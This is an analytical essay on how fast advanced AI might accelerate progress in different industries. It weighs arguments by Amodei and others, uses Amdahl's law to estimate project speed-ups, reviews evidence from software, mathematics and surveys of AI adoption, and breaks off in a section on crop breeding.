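# Which industries advanced AI would speed up first, and how fast

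## The claim that better intelligence could improve every industry

A number of people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to speed up technical progress across most of the economy, including farming, metals and medicine. They reason that industries are built on human thinking. People bred the wheat, developed the steel for the plough and scheduled the grain trains, and most of them had little time, patchy data and only their own intelligence to work with. Machines that think better than those people did, and exist in far greater numbers, should be able to improve nearly all of this work, and the dispute is mostly about how quickly they would do it.

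AI has so far affected some fields much more than others. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Meanwhile, long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago, as the economist Noah Smith noted earlier in 2026 in his newsletter, Noahpinion.

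### The argument, premise by premise

Stripped down, the argument has four steps:

1. Industries are products of human thought.
2. No industry is near its physical limits.
3. AI can supply more thought, and better thought, in unlimited copies.
4. So every industry can improve, and fast.

The claim that industries are products of human thought is nearly true, but much of the knowledge behind them came from trial and error. Farmers, for example, saved seed from their best plants for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of inheritance. This took human effort too, but the slow part was waiting for the harvest.

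Whether an industry is near its physical limits depends on what one measures. A large electric motor already turns well over 90 percent of the electricity it draws into motion, so no human or AI designer will double its efficiency. That limit doesn't apply to the motor's price or the months a factory waits for delivery. The argument's main defenders haven't checked this premise trade by trade across the economy, which would be a big job. The phrase "unlimited copies" is also imprecise, since every copy needs chips and power, though the number of copies can grow far faster than the number of human experts.

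The main problem with the argument is its last step, which concludes that improvement would be fast. The three premises support the view that wheat, steel and timetables could all be much better than they are, but they don't establish how soon. The conclusion also requires the assumption that thinking takes up most of the time, which is false in many industries.

### Powerful AI, and what people expect from it

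Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made a well-known version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He built it around what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The system can use whatever a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a keyboard and the internet, and it can work on a task alone for days or weeks, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. It can run in millions of copies, which can work on separate problems or together, and each copy takes in information and acts at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

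In 2024 Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) considered its arrival likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers add computing power. The argument about industries doesn't depend on the date because it concerns the five to ten years after powerful AI exists.

Amodei rejects both the view that superior intelligence would solve every technical problem within days in those years and the view that data and social habits already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human thinking would add almost nothing. He guesses that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he widened this to a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade", and repeated an earlier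 suggestion that economies might grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. Those figures don't quite match. An economy growing at an ordinary 2 percent a year becomes about 7.2 times bigger in a century. Ten years at 20 percent would make it 6.2 times bigger, but ten years at 10 percent would make it only 2.6 times bigger, equal to about 48 years of ordinary growth. Amodei thinks slow adoption by firms will do little more than give workers some time.

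Amodei's latest restatement is more guarded. After Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, he again said that AI working alongside people could compress a century of medical progress into a decade. But he added that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and clinical trials will still take time, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*.

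MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar "century in a decade" by counting research effort instead. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They measure AI's research effort as the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution, and estimate that on current trends this number would grow at least 25-fold a year. That figure is the product of two trends. Each year, developers have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and a given amount of computing power can run about ten times as many copies of a model of fixed ability. Once AI's effort matches the human total, the combined total starts growing at close to AI's rate.

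MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to rise 600-fold over a decade, roughly doubling every year, for progress to run at ten times the usual rate. The requirement is more than tenfold because their model includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy discoveries early, so each further step takes more work than the last (the "fishing out" effect), and people working on the same thing at the same time each get less done ("stepping on toes"). In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years, or about ten-million-fold in total. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the projected growth still exceeds it by a factor of about a thousand. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

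That allowance is the questionable part of the calculation. If a trial has to follow patients for five years, it takes five years whether the effort behind it has risen tenfold or ten-million-fold, so a multiplier on effort is the wrong way to represent the wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human labour into designing the most informative experiments, learn more from old data, and use simulations in place of some physical tests. Their main answer is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and the fields that rely on simulation might raise it past a century's worth of progress even if medicine and high-energy physics made none.

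That may well be right, but it is no longer a claim about every industry. An average of that kind could hold even if nothing changed in how people grow food or make cement. It is also a poor guide to total output if production has a weak link, an essential task that caps output however well the other tasks go.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the boldest version of the claim a few days after the Riemann proof. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes his view that the remaining obstacles to models greatly surpassing people in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Wang no longer counts intelligence among them. Plumbing presumably means connecting a model to the data, software and equipment that a job involves. Wang dates the change to December 2024, when models began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American mathematics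 competition for school students. Those problems already demanded more raw intelligence than most engineering or business work does, so a lack of it "was not the bottleneck" in other fields, as Wang puts it in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

Wang infers that AI will probably contribute more to progress than the best humans in nearly every field. That may be right, but it depends on how quickly the three remaining gaps close, and one of them, experimentation, takes years in farming or medicine. Intelligence may also still be a gap. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of ability that proved the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

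ASI-Bench tests models on sixty research projects from eleven sciences, each attempted with four levels of help, from a full written procedure down to little more than the goal and the data. According to the newsletter Turing Post, scores collapsed when the written procedure was removed, and removing the remaining help made little further difference. This fits Wang's diagnosis of missing know-how, but it fits less well with the idea that intelligence is no longer the problem, since working out a procedure from a goal and a data set is a large part of what people mean by being good at research.

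### Five things that hold intelligence back

Economists speak of the marginal returns to labour, land or capital, meaning how much more gets done if one adds some of it and keeps everything else the same. An air force gains from hiring more pilots if it has idle planes, but not if its pilots are already waiting for planes. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence. Its marginal returns are high where thinking is scarce and low where something else holds progress back. He lists five such limiting factors.

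One limit is the speed of the outside world. Even a brilliant baker has to wait for dough to rise. Cells and animals also grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and people take time to answer messages. Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so the waits add up, and Amodei accepts that a big project may have a minimum length that more intelligence can't reduce.

Missing data also limits what intelligence can do. A mechanic who hears about a rattle over the phone can think of ten causes but can't choose between them without seeing the car. Amodei's example is particle physics, which has plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to tell which is true. A superintelligent physicist would be stuck too, though it might help get a larger accelerator built sooner.

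Intrinsic complexity is another limit on what better intelligence can do. No forecaster can tell in January whether it will rain on a particular day in June, because small errors compound in a chaotic system. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, halving the error in today's measurements extends the useful forecast by only one day, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it by about ten. More computing power does not remove this limit.

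Human constraints are the most familiar of the five to anyone who has waited months for a permit to build a house extension that took an afternoon to draw. Amodei includes laws, such as clinical trial requirements, as well as people's habits and the behaviour of governments. He says regulation or misplaced fear has reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. Not everyone would agree that the fears were misplaced, but powerful AI would face them either way.

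Physical laws are the last limit. Bringing a litre of tap water to the boil takes about 335 kilojoules, so a 3-kilowatt kettle needs nearly two minutes, and a more intelligent designer could do little to shorten that. Chips become unreliable above a certain density of transistors, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei thinks all of these limits except physical laws soften with time as intelligence "routes around" them. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build instruments to collect missing data, or improve the science enough that a drug needs fewer and cheaper trials. He also expects AI to improve AI, but he thinks this will affect the world less than many people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will come to limit it.

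Working around a slow step has drawbacks, though. Soda bread avoids the wait for yeast, but it doesn't turn out the same as yeast bread. And before researchers can trust cells in a dish to stand in for animals, they have to compare the two, which means running the slow animal experiments at least once more. So a field's progress could look disappointing in the first years after powerful AI arrives, even if it looks spectacular later.

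### How much faster a whole project goes

The effect of a limiting factor on a single project is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of the project's elapsed time that consists of thinking: reading, designing, calculating, deciding. The rest goes on waiting, building, growing, testing and getting permission. If thinking becomes k times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

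speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run in sequence.

If a ten-year project includes four years of thinking and AI does that thinking 100 times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks. The other six years don't change, so the project takes 6.04 years, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. With thinking only 10 times faster, the project would take 6.4 years. Going from 10 to 100 times faster therefore saves about four months, and even instant thinking could not bring the total below six years.

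For the project to go ten times faster it would have to finish in one year. Thinking uses up two weeks of that, and the remaining six years of work would have to fit into about eleven and a half months. That is a more than sixfold cut in the part of the project that isn't thinking. The speed-up depends far more on p than on how good the AI is:

| Share of time that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
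|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Optimists can fairly object that "nothing else changes" is a harsh assumption. Suppose the six slow years are three two-year rounds of testing, because the first two designs failed. If better thinking produces a design that passes the first time, the project takes 2.04 years, and the speed-up rises from 1.7 to 4.9. That is much more than faster thinking could achieve alone, but it is still only about half of tenfold, even with every design right at the first attempt.

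The formula also applies to a single project, while a century of progress consists of many. Suppose a century's work in some field amounts to ten of these ten-year projects. If each project needs the result of the one before, a speed-up of 1.7 shortens the century to about 60 years. But if the projects are independent, and people did them one at a time only because they had too few researchers, AI could do the thinking for all ten at once. With enough laboratories and staff, all ten would then finish in about six years, even though no single project went even twice as fast.

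Amodei's forecast for biology relies on something like the second case. He thinks that many important discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of one another, so AI could work on them in parallel on top of a fixed delay. This explains why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, which would otherwise be a strange pair of opinions. Someone who agrees with him about everything AI can do, but thinks that most discoveries depend on earlier ones, should expect much less progress. Even if the discoveries are independent, pursuing them in parallel would still require enough laboratories.

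### Does intelligence itself have diminishing returns?

Up to here more intelligence has always meant better thinking, with the limits lying elsewhere. Some people doubt that too.

In March 2026 François Chollet, a researcher who specialises in measuring AI's abilities, suggested that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which hardly shows once the ball is very round, whereas people tend to picture a tower that can always go higher. He grants that clever humans haven't quite reached the bound, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

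Noahpinion also cites a related argument by the investor Clifford Sosin, who says that people have a few scattered facts and use reasoning to fill in the space between them. A better reasoner does extremely well where that space is smooth and answers are easy to check, as in coding, mathematics and most administrative work. But Sosin argues that most of the world consists of complex systems where the space is not smooth. There, a smarter reasoner "doesn't produce new facts", so someone still has to gather them by observation.

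In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) see AI as a technology like electricity and the internet, with effects that may be transformative without being different in kind. Part of their case is irreducible error, the error that remains in even the best predictions because the outcome is partly random. If a bent coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, anyone who has noticed will always call heads and be right 60 percent of the time, and a superintelligence that knows only how the coin is bent can do no better. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many important areas trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Only a clear and lasting AI lead over the best human teams, not a draw, would refute that prediction.

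Sosin, Narayanan and Kapoor are largely describing two of Amodei's limiting factors, missing data and intrinsic complexity, but they think those factors govern far more of life than he does. Their election example may make the outlook for industry seem worse than it is. No one can rerun an election with a different candidate, but a steelmaker can cast an alloy again to test its strength and will get much the same result. More trials can often remove uncertainty in industry, but they take time, which leads back to the six slow years.

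Smith takes the possibility of a ceiling seriously and raised it himself a year before Chollet did. He observed that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to get lunch. It may be impossible to be much better than that at choosing lunch. In his replies in Noahpinion, Smith grants the ceiling but argues that AI could still raise productivity enormously.

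The simplest reply is that AI can be copied. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which no one knows how to raise much, but an economy can always put part of its output into building data centres to run more copies of AI. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. Copying helps even if AI is no cleverer than a person. It does not shorten the six slow years of the ten-year project, but it lets many more such projects start, provided there are laboratories and workers for them. Smith also expects AI to pick up the unwritten tricks that make some factories better than others.

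His more speculative reply concerns patterns too complex for people to grasp. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws behind human language and made little progress. Then language models learned to use language reliably, and nobody can write down how they do it. Smith calls such regularities "cloud laws", which a machine can exploit but which are too diffuse for one person to hold in mind or explain to another. If plasmas, turbulent air or whole economies follow cloud laws, AI might control things that science has never explained. This would also weaken Chollet's claim that people with good tools can keep up, because members of a team can only share knowledge in pieces small enough to explain.

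Language is the only case in that argument that anyone has shown to be true, and it is unusually favourable because people had already written down an enormous amount of it before the models existed. Nothing comparable exists for plasmas, and collecting that much data means running machines for years. Cloud laws could therefore be a large opportunity in industries that already record what they do in detail, but a distant one elsewhere.

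Copying is probably much the stronger of the two replies, because it requires no new discovery about the universe.

### Estimating how hard each technology is

Much of this disagreement comes from arguing about intelligence in general. Denain and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, address this in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). They start with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast that a large population of superhuman AIs will develop things like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. The forecast assumes first that AIs will become extremely capable soon after they take over AI research, and second that extremely capable AIs can then build more or less anything in a couple of years. Denain and Ho find the first assumption quite plausible but note that hardly anyone has examined the second. A nuclear weapon is harder to develop than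 an axe, no matter who develops it, and a forecast that ignores such differences can't be much of a guide to dates.

Denain and Ho suggest picking one technology, defining it concretely, and stating assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they run, and what physical equipment they control. They would then estimate how much time or what resources those workers would need, and vary the assumptions to see which ones matter. The only public example they could think of was by Damon Binder, who studied how fast an economy with abundant robot labour could expand its solar power.

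Epoch AI cites two successes in answer to the objection that the future is too uncertain for such exercises to be worth anything. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of a rocket and calculated that liquid fuels could give it enough speed to leave the Earth, while gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide relay of three satellites, in fixed positions above the equator, about 19 years in advance. Denain and Ho admit that they picked these cases to make the point and that a full list of failures might look far less encouraging. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that a route to space existed, not how long it would take, and a forecast of how fast industries will speed up needs that timing.

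Another objection is that nobody can model a mind much better than their own, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. They have a stronger answer to this one, which is to assume a billion AIs, each only as good as the top human experts. If these could build the technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too, so there is no need to model the smarter ones. If they could not, that doesn't prove smarter AIs would fail, but the estimate at least shows what the expert-level ones lacked, and the next question is whether greater intelligence would supply it.

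Listing the steps from idea to widespread use is easier for a crop or a medicine than for a starship, because the steps already exist and people know roughly how long each one takes. Such a list, or stage timetable, shows how much of the total time is spent thinking. It also names the other stages, such as a growing season, a trial, a permit or the construction of a factory, and gives the length of each. Anyone who expects the industry to go ten times faster then has to say which stages will get shorter.

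## Software, mathematics and office work

A programmer can change a website, run the tests, fix what fails and release the result in an afternoon. If customers complain, she can restore the old version. The whole job happens on a computer, which an AI can also operate. She doesn't need a permit, and mistakes usually do little damage. The tests take minutes, whereas a wheat breeder who makes a bad choice in spring doesn't find out until after the harvest. Mathematicians and many office workers have some of the same advantages as programmers.

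These conditions also make it easier to train an AI for the work. Models could learn from the enormous amount of code and mathematics online. Developers then improve them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick, inexpensive way to check millions of attempts. Software tests can do this for code, but nobody can be sure whether a five-year business plan works until the five years are over.

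In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures on which progress had sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. The researchers warn that harder-to-check work may not have gained as much, so fast progress in coding is rather weak evidence about industries with slow feedback.

### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematics has these advantages most fully, because its product is an argument and a computer can check every step. According to HeadTopics' Japanese report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Alpöge began serious work on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 6 October 2026, found the decisive combination of methods on 15 November and published five days later.

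Levent Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Nobody could read all 17 million lines, but Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks each step against the basic rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes this kind of software as literal, the opposite of a fuzzy, statistical language model. HeadTopics reported that two independent checkers accepted the whole proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about 3. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the day after publication, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*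 (2026).

A checker guarantees only that the steps lead to the final statement. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't assume its conclusion. Mathematicians checked both, which was much less work than reading 17 million lines, and found that the proof rests on three standard assumptions that Lean users accept everywhere.

Understanding the proof will take longer. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet follow all of the arguments, and other researchers are trying to turn the code into explanations that specialists can read, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The discovery took about six weeks and the checking took minutes, but the million-dollar prize will take years, because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among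 mathematicians. Mathematics is unusual in that these delays don't make the result less true, whereas an untested drug or an unbuilt bridge is of little use, however good the design.

Most software falls in between. It runs on the same computers as Lean, but hardly anyone can write down exactly what a payroll system should do in every case. Its tests therefore catch only the errors somebody thought of.

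### Forty-five times the code, twice the progress

Anthropic reported in the documents for its stock market debut that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to the company's figures in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic didn't define a "contribution" or state how much of the code goes into use without human edits.

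Lines of code are a poor measure of value. Within a week of the Riemann proof, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. The short version proves the same theorem and is far more useful to anyone who wants to understand it, but measured by line count it would be a loss of 99.6 percent. Good programmers have always deleted code, and line counts become even less informative when code takes almost no effort to produce.

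A better measure is how fast the company's product improves. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. It found that the company's models had improved on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that share. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

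Amdahl's law suggests roughly how both numbers could be true. If AI made part of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, an overall speed-up of 1.9 means that the faster part used to take about 52 percent of the time. Doing that part instantly would raise the overall speed-up only to about 2.1. But if staff overrate themselves and the true individual gain is threefold, the faster part was 71 percent of the work and the ceiling is about 3.5. Both calculations are only illustrations, since growth in test scores isn't the same as project speed. The work that AI leaves unchanged includes large training runs, which take weeks on thousands of chips even if the script that starts them is written quickly.

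The 1.9 figure is open to dispute. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's headcount did grow more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. OpenAI appears to have sped up less. Its internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured across the field since late 2024, although the two indexes combine different tests. A doubling of speed at one leading company seems plausible, but no public evidence suggests a 12-fold or 45-fold gain.

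### What happens in controlled trials

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR study, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

That result came from tools that are now out of date. METR repeated the experiment with newer ones and in February 2026 reported signs of a speed-up, but by then many programmers didn't want to work without AI even for an experiment, and METR considered the estimate unreliable. Their reluctance is some evidence that the newer tools help, though the programmers in the 2025 study also liked the tools that slowed them down.

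One way around the problem is to give everyone AI and vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours to speed up a model-training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task, and because everyone had AI, it couldn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. But such a large gain from changing the model alone suggests that the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to the present.

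METR's best-known measurement is of how much an AI can do by itself. Researchers collect tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and record or estimate how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached more than five hours, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that in November public models were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

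Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs, and the horizon is much shorter under a stricter one. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, managed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, as the newsletter fasterplease reported in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. At 80 percent reliability its horizon was about four hours. Long tasks are also hard to calibrate. In METR's January set, 31 of the 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Changing the set alone shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

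AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, may handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, because real work is messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the tasks their agents can complete with 80 percent reliability. He got 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for vague instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

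Part of that gap exists because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer. A specialist working on familiar code may be as much as ten times faster, so a task that counts as three hours in the benchmark might take the specialist 20 minutes. That would still leave a gap of three or four times. The most likely cause of the rest is that test designers need tasks with clear right answers, which many tasks at work don't have. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

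### The work moves to checking

OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by task, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. They did better at communication (69 percent) and analysis (58 percent) than at building research infrastructure (43 percent), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

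This makes the cost of checking very important. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability s, and checking its work takes c hours. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task by hand. Then, counting only human time,

speed-up = T / (c + (1 − s)T)

For a three-hour task, this gives:

| Agent's success rate | Half an hour to check | One hour to check |
|---|---|---|
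| 25% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 46% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 79% | 2.7 | 1.8 |

A number below 1 means the person would have been quicker alone. The programmers of 2025 may well have been in that part of the table, because they knew their code very well and their tools often failed on it. The formula underestimates the speedup when people fix a failed attempt instead of starting again, as they often can, and overestimates it when the checker misses a failure.

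For decades, programmers have used automatic tests to check some of their work. Office work is much harder to check automatically. Somebody has to know an unhappy customer to judge whether an AI's draft reply will help, and a well-written sales plan may still lose money next year. So AI may well do most of the drafting in offices long before it saves most of the time that office work takes.

### Who uses AI, and what "use" means

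Surveys of AI use at work disagree widely, mostly because their questions differ. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. In November 2025, firms employing 11 percent of workers said yes, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*. A manager whose accountant used a chatbot for emails could honestly have answered no. When the Bureau later asked instead about use in any business function, the share of firms answering yes rose from about 10 percent to about 17 percent.

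The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, collects national surveys that usually cover firms with at least ten employees and ask whether they use any AI technology. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026) summarised a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reported on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners. They had all been through the bank's training programme and were a keener group than average.

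| Survey | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2025 | Producing goods or services with AI in the past two weeks, weighted by employment | 11% |
| OECD, 2025 | The firm uses any AI technology | 20% |
| NBER, November 2025 to January 2026 | The firm uses any AI technology, according to an executive | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | The owner uses AI in the business | 86% |
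| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | AI is fully part of core operations | 15% |

The last two rows come from the same owners in the same month, and they are probably the most informative pair in the table.

AI use varies as much by industry as by definition. In a breakdown by Census economists in early 2024, about 18 percent of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI, compared with 1.4 percent in construction. Agriculture was just as low, although the survey leaves out farms and covers only businesses such as forestry, fishing and farm services. Firms that didn't use AI most often said it didn't apply to their business. These rates must be higher by now, but the order probably hasn't changed much. In the 2026 Goldman survey, service businesses were still ahead of those that sell products, both in daily use and in making AI part of their operations, according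 to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the occupation whose tasks they resemble. In the first edition, in February 2025, computing and mathematics accounted for 37 percent of conversations, and farming, fishing and forestry for 0.1 percent. These are shares of one company's traffic, so they can't show how many farmers use AI. A farmer's question to Claude about a tax form counts under accounting, and a farmer's use of a sprayer that recognises weeds with a camera doesn't appear in the data.

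AI has so far had little visible effect on most firms. In the NBER survey, 89 percent of executives reported no effect on productivity between 2023 and 2025, and more than 90 percent reported none on employment. On average, AI raised sales per employee by 0.29 percent. The executives used it for about an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the following three years, which would be respectable for an ordinary new technology but far short of a century of progress in a decade. But most of their experience came before the agents of 2026, and executives who use AI so little may not be the best judges of its effects.

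### How fast can organisations change?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and spreading those products through the economy, each of which happens at its own speed. A new model can appear overnight, but adoption takes longer because firms have to work out which tasks to hand over, rewrite their procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous.

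Their main historical example is the electric motor. At first factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the floor around the flow of work, which also meant training people differently. This took nearly 40 years. A firm that adds a chatbot to its old procedures is arguably at the stage of the single big motor, and the gap between 86 percent and 15 percent in the Goldman survey is what one would expect.

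Software is the hardest case to reconcile with this view, because it shows that organisations can change quickly. In about two years, Anthropic went from having people write its code to having Claude write nearly all of it. Its internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026 and has exceeded its payroll, excluding stock, since April.

Anthropic is an unusual company, though. It makes the tool, employs people who understand it, and has a strong incentive to show customers what it can do. It also grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82 percent of its staff had arrived in the previous 21 months and had few old habits at Anthropic to give up. A 100-year-old insurer would have to retrain people who know how things are done there and whose knowledge it still needs. Among the small firms in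 the Goldman survey that use AI, only 19 percent use coding tools and 18 percent use agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that established firms will change slowly, and wrong if they mean that whole industries must, because new firms can take customers from old ones. In 1900 a new firm with a better factory layout first had to build a factory, whereas a new software firm needs laptops, subscriptions and a few people who know what customers want, and it can organise its work around AI from the first day. Where buyers can switch easily, as they can with many apps and some office services, AI could spread in a few years instead of decades. It will spread more slowly in banking or government, where a newcomer needs a licence or can't enter at all.

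## Breeding and gene-editing new crops

A new wheat variety takes ten years or more to reach farmers, and most of that time goes to growing the plants. Even if AI helped breeders decide which plants to cross and which offspring to keep a hundred times faster, it would save months at most. To speed up breeding by much more, AI would have to reduce the number of growing seasons needed.

Faster crop breeding could bring large rewards. In the second half of the twentieth century, modern breeding drove yield growth of more than 200 percent in wheat, 150 percent in maize and 100 percent in rice, according to *AI and Global Food Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Fertiliser and irrigation also contributed. Wheat yields took about fifty years to triple, growing roughly 2.2 percent a year. Hyper-acceleration would mean fitting decades of such progress into a few harvests.

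### From the first cross to the farmer's field

Conventional breeding begins with a cross between two good parents. In a crop like wheat, the offspring are a genetic mixture, so the breeder lets them self-pollinate for several generations, keeping the best each time, until a line breeds true, meaning its seed grows into plants just like it. According to *AI & big data* (2026), from the German plant research institute IPK, the most promising lines then go into trials at many sites, followed by official variety trials before release.

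Genomic selection changes how the breeder chooses. A computer predicts each plant's performance from its DNA, so she can throw out a poor one as a seedling instead of growing its descendants for several seasons. Gene editing takes a variety that is already good and changes chosen letters of its DNA, usually with CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen spot. Here are typical lengths in years for a crop such as winter wheat:

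| Stage | Conventional breeding | Genomic selection | Gene editing | Does AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and cross parents, or choose and edit a gene | 1 | 1 | 1–2 | The choosing, but not the growing |
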